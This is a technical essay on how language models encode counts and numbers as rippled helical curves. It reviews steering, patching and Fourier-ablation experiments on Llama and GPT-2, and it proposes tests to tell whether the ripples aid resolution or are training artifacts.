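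The two rows for the principal components are the best evidence that shape matters. Llama represents the count mainly in those directions, and its own averages were a useful target there, while the ideal helix was almost useless. Both targets put the values in the same order, so later layers may depend on details of the existing curve. But the targets differ in both slope and waves, so the comparison doesn't show which details matter.

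The average error is also a poor measure of resolution. Llama's original average is high largely because it sometimes breaks a line 40 to more than 100 characters too early. Training mostly removed these large errors, but fast ripples should mainly prevent small ones. The experiment also can't show whether faster ripples help, because none of the ideal targets contains a wave faster than one cycle.

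### Why copying the better curve didn't help

Todd and colleagues also copied the trained model's coordinates on the three probe directions into the original model. If the cleaner helix had caused the improvement, copying the coordinates should have reproduced most of that improvement. But the error fell only to 12.9 characters, and copying them from the model with ordinary fine-tuning gave the same result.

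Their deletion experiments suggest that Llama gets the count mainly from somewhere other than the three probe directions, even though the count can be read from them. This would explain why improving the count in those directions changes little. Deleting the top three principal components at layer 5 raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Deleting the three probe directions had little effect at widths up to 150.

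They then copied the directions in which the two models' activations differed most. At layer 5, copying 16 directions raised the error to 16.1, copying 64 left it almost unchanged at 13.6, and copying 1,024 reduced it to 9.3. Between layers 14 and 20, copying 64 directions was enough to reduce the error to about 9.3. The improvement is therefore spread across many dimensions at layer 5 and concentrated in fewer dimensions in later layers.

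The same researchers also studied a second task, with questions such as "What month is four months after June?" They trained the model to bring its vectors for the starting month and the number of added months closer to circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 percent. Copying only the trained circles into the original model gave 37.3 percent, but copying the 16 directions that differed most between the two models gave 68.9 percent. Those directions mainly held the *sum* of the two numbers, which the training had not targeted. The cleaner inputs had led the model to compute a cleaner sum, which it held in different directions from the circles.

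On this task, the circles did better than an evenly spaced line, which reached 60.5 percent. But a circle with a period of 2 reached about 63 percent on its own, even though it records only whether a number is odd or even, which isn't enough to identify a month. Training one component must therefore have improved others, so these results don't show that the model needs waves. To find out which components a model uses, researchers have to change them while the model's weights stay fixed.

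### Fast and slow waves in addition

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on a different task in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add two numbers up to 260, so the answer is always between 0 and 520. Each layer raises or lowers the scores of the possible answers, and a Fourier transform splits these changes into waves over the 521 numbers. The researchers removed either the slow waves or the fast ones (with periods of about 10 or less) in the attention layers, in the MLP layers (which process each token separately) or in both.

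| Layers changed | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

With no waves removed, the model's accuracy was 99.7 percent. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the correct last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, the errors were smaller than 6. This fits the trade-off explanation, which predicts that slow waves separate distant numbers and fast waves separate close ones. The same design trained from scratch on addition alone developed no strong fast waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

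The result doesn't transfer directly to character counts. The strongest fast waves in GPT-2 XL have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which probably come from the decimal system. The filter also acts on scores for answers instead of a stored count. But the waves could help for a similar reason. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* suggests that knowing whether a number is odd helps a model distinguish 17 from 16 and 18, which are very close together on a circle of 100 numbers. The company calls this an open question.

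Fast waves can also be present without being useful. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that LSTMs, an older type of language model, learn number vectors with strong waves at particular frequencies, yet probes can't recover remainders from them. Finding fast ripples in a count curve therefore doesn't show that the model depends on them, which has to be tested by removing the ripples.

### The missing experiment

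The test for character counts would remove the faster waves and keep the monotone component. Llama-3.1-8B is a poor choice because its curve has little beyond the first three components. Haiku would be better, but outsiders can't access its internals. Among the open models that T-Tech measured, Gemma-2-9B is the most promising because its fourth component is still sizable.

The researcher would first find the steadily rising direction, using the measure suggested earlier for Llama. The waves lie in the remaining directions of the count subspace, at right angles to this one, and the researcher would sort them by number of cycles. Replacing each token's coordinates on the fast waves with their overall average would remove those waves and leave the steady rise intact. It would be best to do this only in the input to the boundary heads' queries, because other heads might otherwise rebuild the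 missing waves. As a control, the researcher would remove random directions with the same variance.

Confusion between neighboring counts and confusion between distant counts need separate measurements. For neighboring counts, the researcher could compare the newline probability when the next word just fits with the probability when it is one character too long. A larger difference would mean that the model separates the counts better. For distant counts, the researcher could record how often the model predicts a newline more than 20 characters too early.

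If the ripples provide resolution, removing them should increase the first kind of error and leave the second almost unchanged. As a rough guide, removing the two faster circles from the earlier code with one, two and three cycles raises its calculated error from 1.1 characters to 4.1, or to 2.4 if the remaining circle grows to restore the original vector length. If the model uses only the order of the values, removing the ripples should not change either kind of error much. Removing the slow components and keeping the fast ones should have the opposite effect, with errors concentrated at the gaps where the remaining waves realign.

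Sliding predicts a different pattern, because a boundary head needs both the sine and the cosine of each wave. If the researcher removes only one, that wave's contribution depends on the line width itself as well as on the number of characters remaining, so line breaking should get much worse at some widths than at others. Removing both should make the comparison less precise by about the same amount at every width.

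A quicker first test would modify Gurnee and colleagues' replacement experiment, which moved the whole vector from 42 to 38. The researcher could move only the slope to 38 and leave the ripples at 42, then do the reverse. The newline prediction would show which part has more influence, although these mixed vectors lie off the curve and the model may handle them badly.

Removing the ripples in the main experiment also produces off-curve vectors. Because the later layers learned to work with a rippled code, this could cause errors even if a smoother code would have worked equally well. The researcher should keep the ripples out and retrain the later layers for a while. If the model still confuses neighboring counts, the ripples were providing resolution that the slope and slow waves couldn't replace. If the errors disappear, the original model depended on its ripples, but a model without them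 could do the task just as well.

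## Which observations would show that ripples are an optimization artifact?

The clearest sign of an optimization artifact would be that the network predicts text at least as well with a smoother code, once the rest of the network has adapted to it. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for character counts or position embeddings. The other tests are less direct, and with some of them a researcher can't distinguish an artifact from a shortage of dimensions without knowing how far training had progressed.

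### Worse codes and equally good codes

If a smoother code would do better than the rippled one, training did not find the best solution. The optimizer may have got stuck in a local minimum, as the simulated particles sometimes do, or training may have ended too early. If a smoother code would do equally well, the ripples come from how training picks among solutions with the same loss.

Replacing the rippled code with the smoother one would improve the model if training failed to find a better code, but not if the two codes perform equally well. The trade-off explanation would be wrong in either case, because the smoother code wouldn't sacrifice any performance.

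Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found tied codes in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear operations. The networks learned which properties belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly. Two networks that started from large random weights learned the same mapping from items to properties, but the similarities between their internal vectors differed. When two networks started from small random weights, these similarities were nearly identical. Small starting weights lead to a solution close to one with the smallest possible weights, and in these networks all smallest-weight solutions have the same similarity matrix.

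Weight decay complicates the definition of an optimization artifact. It penalizes large weights, so if two codes have the same prediction loss, the one that needs smaller weights has the lower total loss. The rippled code could therefore minimize the total loss without predicting text any better than the other code. Supporters of the trade-off explanation could reasonably count this in its favor, since vector length can be one of the quantities traded off. A fair test should therefore report the prediction loss and the weight penalty separately.

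### Strong waves first

Stopping too early can cause ringing because networks often learn the strongest patterns in their data first. In the two-layer networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, the time needed to learn a pattern of strength *s* is

*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

where ε is the pattern's size in the starting weights and τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. A pattern that is twice as strong takes about half as long. The reason is that each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's, so every pattern grows exponentially from a tiny start, at a rate set by its strength. With only one layer of weights, the time is τ ln(*s*/ε), and the network learns all the patterns at nearly the same time.

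When the items form a ring and neighbors share properties, the patterns are waves, and those with the fewest cycles are the strongest. The network therefore learns the wave with one cycle first, then the wave with two, and so on. If training stops partway, the code contains only the waves with few cycles, just as it would if the network had too few dimensions for the others.

This also happens in models trained on real text. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, approximated the word2vec loss by the squared difference between the vectors' inner products and the table of excess co-occurrences described earlier. If the weights start small, the variance of the component for an eigenvalue λ grows as

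*s*²(*t*) = λ / (1 + (λ/*s*₀² − 1) e^(−λ*t*))

where *s*₀² is its starting variance. It reaches half of its final value at about *t* = (1/λ) ln(λ/*s*₀²), the same form as in the two-layer network. They trained embeddings on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, and the components appeared at close to the predicted times, even with word2vec's usual, larger starting weights.

The 2025 paper concludes that comparing fully trained models of different widths is equivalent to watching one sufficiently wide model over the course of training. Early stopping limits the number of components, just as a limit on dimensions does, so either could produce a truncated number code.

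The theory is limited because it assumes small starting weights, one set of vectors for both words in a pair, and a particular weighting of the word pairs. The order of learning also depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, for most of its analysis. But it reports that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, one way of weighting a squared-error loss makes the network learn all the components at the same time. Language models also usually train with optimizers that rescale each weight's steps, which could change the order.

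Longer training may remove components rather than add them. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) discusses embeddings trained on a graph, where training may have to stop early to keep the vectors from collapsing onto the strongest eigenvector. Such a collapse would remove fast waves.

### 150 values in 5 and 9 dimensions

A calculation shows how similar the two causes can look. Suppose 150 values lie on a circle, and the desired similarity falls steadily from 1 to zero over a gap of 15 counts. If the number of dimensions sets the ripples, the *N*/*d* rule puts the first zero in similarity at a gap of 30 counts for five dimensions and 17 for nine. The rule assumes waves of equal strength. For this particular table, the exact gaps are 31 and 19. (These figures leave the average vector in.)

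Now suppose that a network learns this table according to the formula for *s*²(*t*), and that every wave starts with a ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue. Let one unit of time be how long the one-cycle wave takes to reach half of its final variance. The two-cycle wave then takes 1.1 units, the three-cycle wave 1.3, the four-cycle wave 1.6 and the five-cycle wave 2.3. These are the calculated gaps at which similarity first reaches zero:

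| Training time | 5 dimensions | 9 dimensions | 150 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 31 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | 31 | 19 | 17 |
| Fully trained | 31 | 19 | 15, with no ringing |

At time 1.2, the number of dimensions has almost no effect on where the first zero falls. Even the network with 150 dimensions, enough to give every value its own direction, has its first zero at 31. After full training, the three networks clearly differ. A researcher who measures a first zero at 31 in a single model therefore can't tell whether the model had only five dimensions or its training stopped too early. Measuring either a second width or a later checkpoint would show which explanation is right.

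Early stopping can also make the ringing shallower. In the fully trained network with five dimensions, similarity falls to −0.22 and rebounds to 0.17. In the 150-dimensional network stopped at time 1.2, it falls only to −0.10 and rebounds to 0.04. Early stopping cuts off the waves less sharply than the five-dimension limit does, because the three-cycle wave already has a quarter of its final variance while the two-cycle wave has only four fifths. Smaller starting weights would make the cutoff sharper, so faint ringing is a reliable sign of early stopping only if the researcher knows the starting weights.

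Similarities between distant values should also rise and fall during training. In the 150-dimensional network, the calculated similarity at a gap of 75 is 0.04 at time 1.2, −0.05 at time 1.5 and 0.04 again at time 2, before it settles at zero. In the five-dimensional network, it settles at 0.17. Saxe and colleagues describe the same effect in their networks, where the predicted value of "can fly" for a salmon rises and then falls as patterns that raise or lower it appear one after another.

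Early stopping can explain ringing but not why the code has waves at all, since the fully trained 150-dimensional code also has them. If all the waves are equally strong, the network learns them together, so early stopping causes no ringing. The *N*/*d* rule is therefore most accurate for sharply peaked tables, which are also the tables for which early stopping separates the slow waves least.

### What each explanation predicts

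In this table, "training fell short" covers both early stopping and local minima. The data-statistics column assumes that the patterns in the text don't themselves cause ringing.

| Test | Trade-off | Data statistics | Training fell short | Tied codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train much longer | ringing stays | ripples stay, without ringing | ringing fades, unless the code is trapped | no change in loss |
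| Change the random seed | same similarities | same similarities | same if stopped early, often different if trapped | same from small starting weights, different from large ones |
| Change the size of the starting weights | no change after full training | no change after full training | ringing changes at a fixed training time | code changes, loss doesn't |
| Reduce weight decay | less ringing if vector length was the constraint | little change | no clear direction | code may change, prediction loss doesn't |
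| More dimensions, same precision | first zero moves closer, until more dimensions stop helping | no change once there are enough | no change at a fixed training time | no clear direction |
| More precision, same dimensions | fast waves get stronger | no change if the text is the same | fast waves appear sooner | no clear direction |
| Add noise during training | slower waves, or faster ones if the model keeps its accuracy | little change | smoother code if the noise frees a trapped one | code may change, loss doesn't |
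| Start from a hand-built smooth code | ripples develop and loss falls | ripples develop and loss falls | smooth code stays | smooth code stays |
| Compare losses after retraining | rippled code has lower loss | rippled code has lower loss | smooth code has lower loss | equal loss |

The last two tests are the best at identifying an artifact, but they can't distinguish the trade-off from data statistics as the cause of ripples. Changing the number of dimensions can, if the networks have trained for long enough.

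### Training time

Existing evidence gives little support to the idea that ripples disappear with longer training. In the 2023 Anthropic notes that also contain Olah and Batson's toy model, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah report that longer training sometimes produces clean geometric arrangements that wouldn't otherwise exist. But Henighan and Olah's toy models stored separate features instead of an ordered range of values, so the result may not apply to number codes.

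Fine-tuning Llama provides a weak test on a real count. When Todd and colleagues trained it further on ordinary next-token prediction, line breaking improved greatly, but the share of variance that the ideal helix explains rose only from 69 to 73 percent. If the original curve had been an unfinished version of a quite different one, we might expect more change. But the training was brief, and the measurement includes the scatter of individual tokens. It also couldn't have detected new fast waves, because the ideal helix has none.

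The missing evidence is a record of the similarities at successive checkpoints. The Pythia models would suit this test because their developers released checkpoints from throughout training, and T-Tech found compact character-count curves in two of the models. At each checkpoint, a researcher could measure the distances between the average vectors for different character counts and record the gap in count at which those distances first stop growing. If early stopping explains the ripples, that gap should still be shrinking at the last checkpoint, whereas if a limit on dimensions explains them, it should have stopped changing well before the end.

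Very slow learning could still make an artifact hard to detect. In the 150-value example, the weakest waves take more than a thousand times as long to appear as the one-cycle wave. A real model would never train long enough to learn them, so their absence would be permanent in practice, even though it would technically be due to early stopping.

### Seeds, starting weights and a bias that all models share

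Agreement across models is good evidence that the ripples are not an accident of a single training run. Several developers' models have compact character-count curves, and Luo and Love found strong oscillations in the position embeddings of every size of GPT-2. A local minimum that depends on the random starting weights would be unlikely to produce such similar results each time.

However, agreement between networks can't rule out a bias that all gradient training shares. If every network learns slow waves first and stops before it learns the fast ones, they will all have similar truncated codes. A bias of this sort within each group of runs could explain why Stanford's and OpenAI's GPT-2 models have different numbers of loops. Luo and Love suspect that the strongest oscillations are training artifacts, which is compatible with such a bias.

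One way to detect a shared bias is to compute the best code without gradient training. This is possible for the approximate word2vec loss, because the best vectors come directly from the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table. Karkada and colleagues report in their 2025 paper that vectors computed this way solve 66.3 percent of a standard set of word analogies, compared with 65.1 percent for vectors trained on the same loss and 68.0 percent for word2vec itself. These results show no sign that gradient training got stuck in a much worse solution.

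Without a limit on dimensions, the original word2vec loss has its minimum at a different table, based on the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts. The closest low-dimensional approximation to that table solves only 8.4 percent of the analogies. The researchers explain that the loss is very flat around its minimum, so training ends far from it in any realistic amount of time. The vectors from real training can therefore be more useful than an approximation of the unconstrained minimum. A researcher who finds a smoother code with a lower loss should also check how well the model counts or breaks lines with it.

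A proper test of seeds would involve training the same model several times on the same text with different seeds, then comparing the similarity matrices rather than the vectors, which can differ by an arbitrary rotation. Todd and colleagues used three seeds in their Llama experiments, but all three runs started from the same trained model, so the experiments don't test how the original curve formed.

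Experiments should vary the size of the starting weights separately from the seed. Chaudhari found that smaller starting weights delay learning, which fits the formula for learning time but doesn't show whether the final curves differ. If the final curves have different ripples but the same loss, the loss doesn't favor one code over another. If the curves become identical after enough training, the size of the starting weights affects only the timing.

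Weight decay restored word clusters in the wide autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues. Researchers could run an equivalent experiment for ripples by training wide models with and without weight decay and comparing their prediction losses. If ripples appear only with weight decay and the losses are equal, the ripples come from the penalty on large weights.

### Dimensions, precision and noise

The 150-value example shows why the missing experiment, which would vary dimensions and precision separately in a transformer, should compare models only after their similarities have stopped changing. Otherwise, extra dimensions could appear to have no effect just because training ended before the networks learned to use them.

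Raising the required precision is a weak test because the trade-off explanation and early stopping both predict more fast waves at a fixed training time. The trade-off explanation predicts this because higher precision makes fast waves more valuable, and early stopping predicts it because the network learns stronger waves sooner. The particle simulation can't distinguish between the two explanations, since it involves no training. However, Gurnee and colleagues report that with more points and a relatively narrower attracting zone, the simulation's curve approaches one that fills the available space.

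Adding noise makes neighboring values harder to tell apart, which should change the best code, but it can also move the optimizer out of a local minimum. A researcher could separate these effects by adding noise for part of training, then removing it and continuing to train. If the ripples return, that would suggest the code was responding to the noise level. If the code stays smooth and has a lower loss than the original, that would suggest the original was stuck in a local minimum.

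The only related evidence concerns accuracy. When Todd and colleagues left out the part of their training target that reduces the scatter of individual tokens, Llama's average line-breaking error rose from 7.3 to 7.8 characters. They didn't test how the level of scatter affects the shape of the curve that a model learns on its own.

### Starting from a smooth code

GPT-2's position table is best suited to the decisive experiment because its vectors are weights that a researcher can set directly. The researcher would replace the table with a smooth half-turn arc of the same average vector length, freeze it and retrain the rest of the network. As a control, the researcher would freeze the original table and train the rest of the network for the same number of steps.

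Retraining alone would favor the original code, since the other weights have already adapted to its ripples. A fairer test would train networks from scratch, some with the arc and some with a copy of the rippled table. If the arc gives a lower loss, the original training settled on a worse code. If the losses are equal within the variation between seeds, neither code is measurably better. If the rippled table gives a lower loss, the ripples are useful, though perhaps for copying word statistics or comparing positions rather than for resolution.

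The researcher would then let the position vectors change again. If ripples develop and the loss falls, gradient training can reach the better code from a smooth start. If ripples develop but the loss stays the same, weight decay or random drift is probably responsible. If the arc stays smooth despite its higher loss, it is trapped, so the lack of movement wouldn't show that smooth codes are as good as rippled ones.

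Another useful test for traps is to add dimensions temporarily, as Gurnee and colleagues do with their particles. In notes from Anthropic, Henighan and Olah describe a small network with two hidden dimensions that sometimes places its training examples on two circles of different sizes, which they think is probably a quirk of optimization in two dimensions. Researchers could train a position table with a few extra dimensions and then gradually remove them. If the resulting table were smoother and had a lower loss than one that never had the extra dimensions, the ordinary code would have been trapped.

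The closest existing experiment for character counts trained Llama toward evenly spaced points on a line. The target controlled only one direction, so the curve could still ripple in all the others, and the experiment did not test a ripple-free code. A better version would use an arc as the target in the directions that encode the count and penalize any higher-frequency waves there.

Training a model toward a chosen geometry and measuring its accuracy could detect a harmful code. In the month-arithmetic task, Todd and colleagues trained Llama toward the usual circles but assigned the values to the points at random, and accuracy fell from 36.3 to 10.2 percent. The next step would be to train a model toward the arc, remove the geometric target, continue with ordinary next-token prediction and measure whether the fast waves come back.
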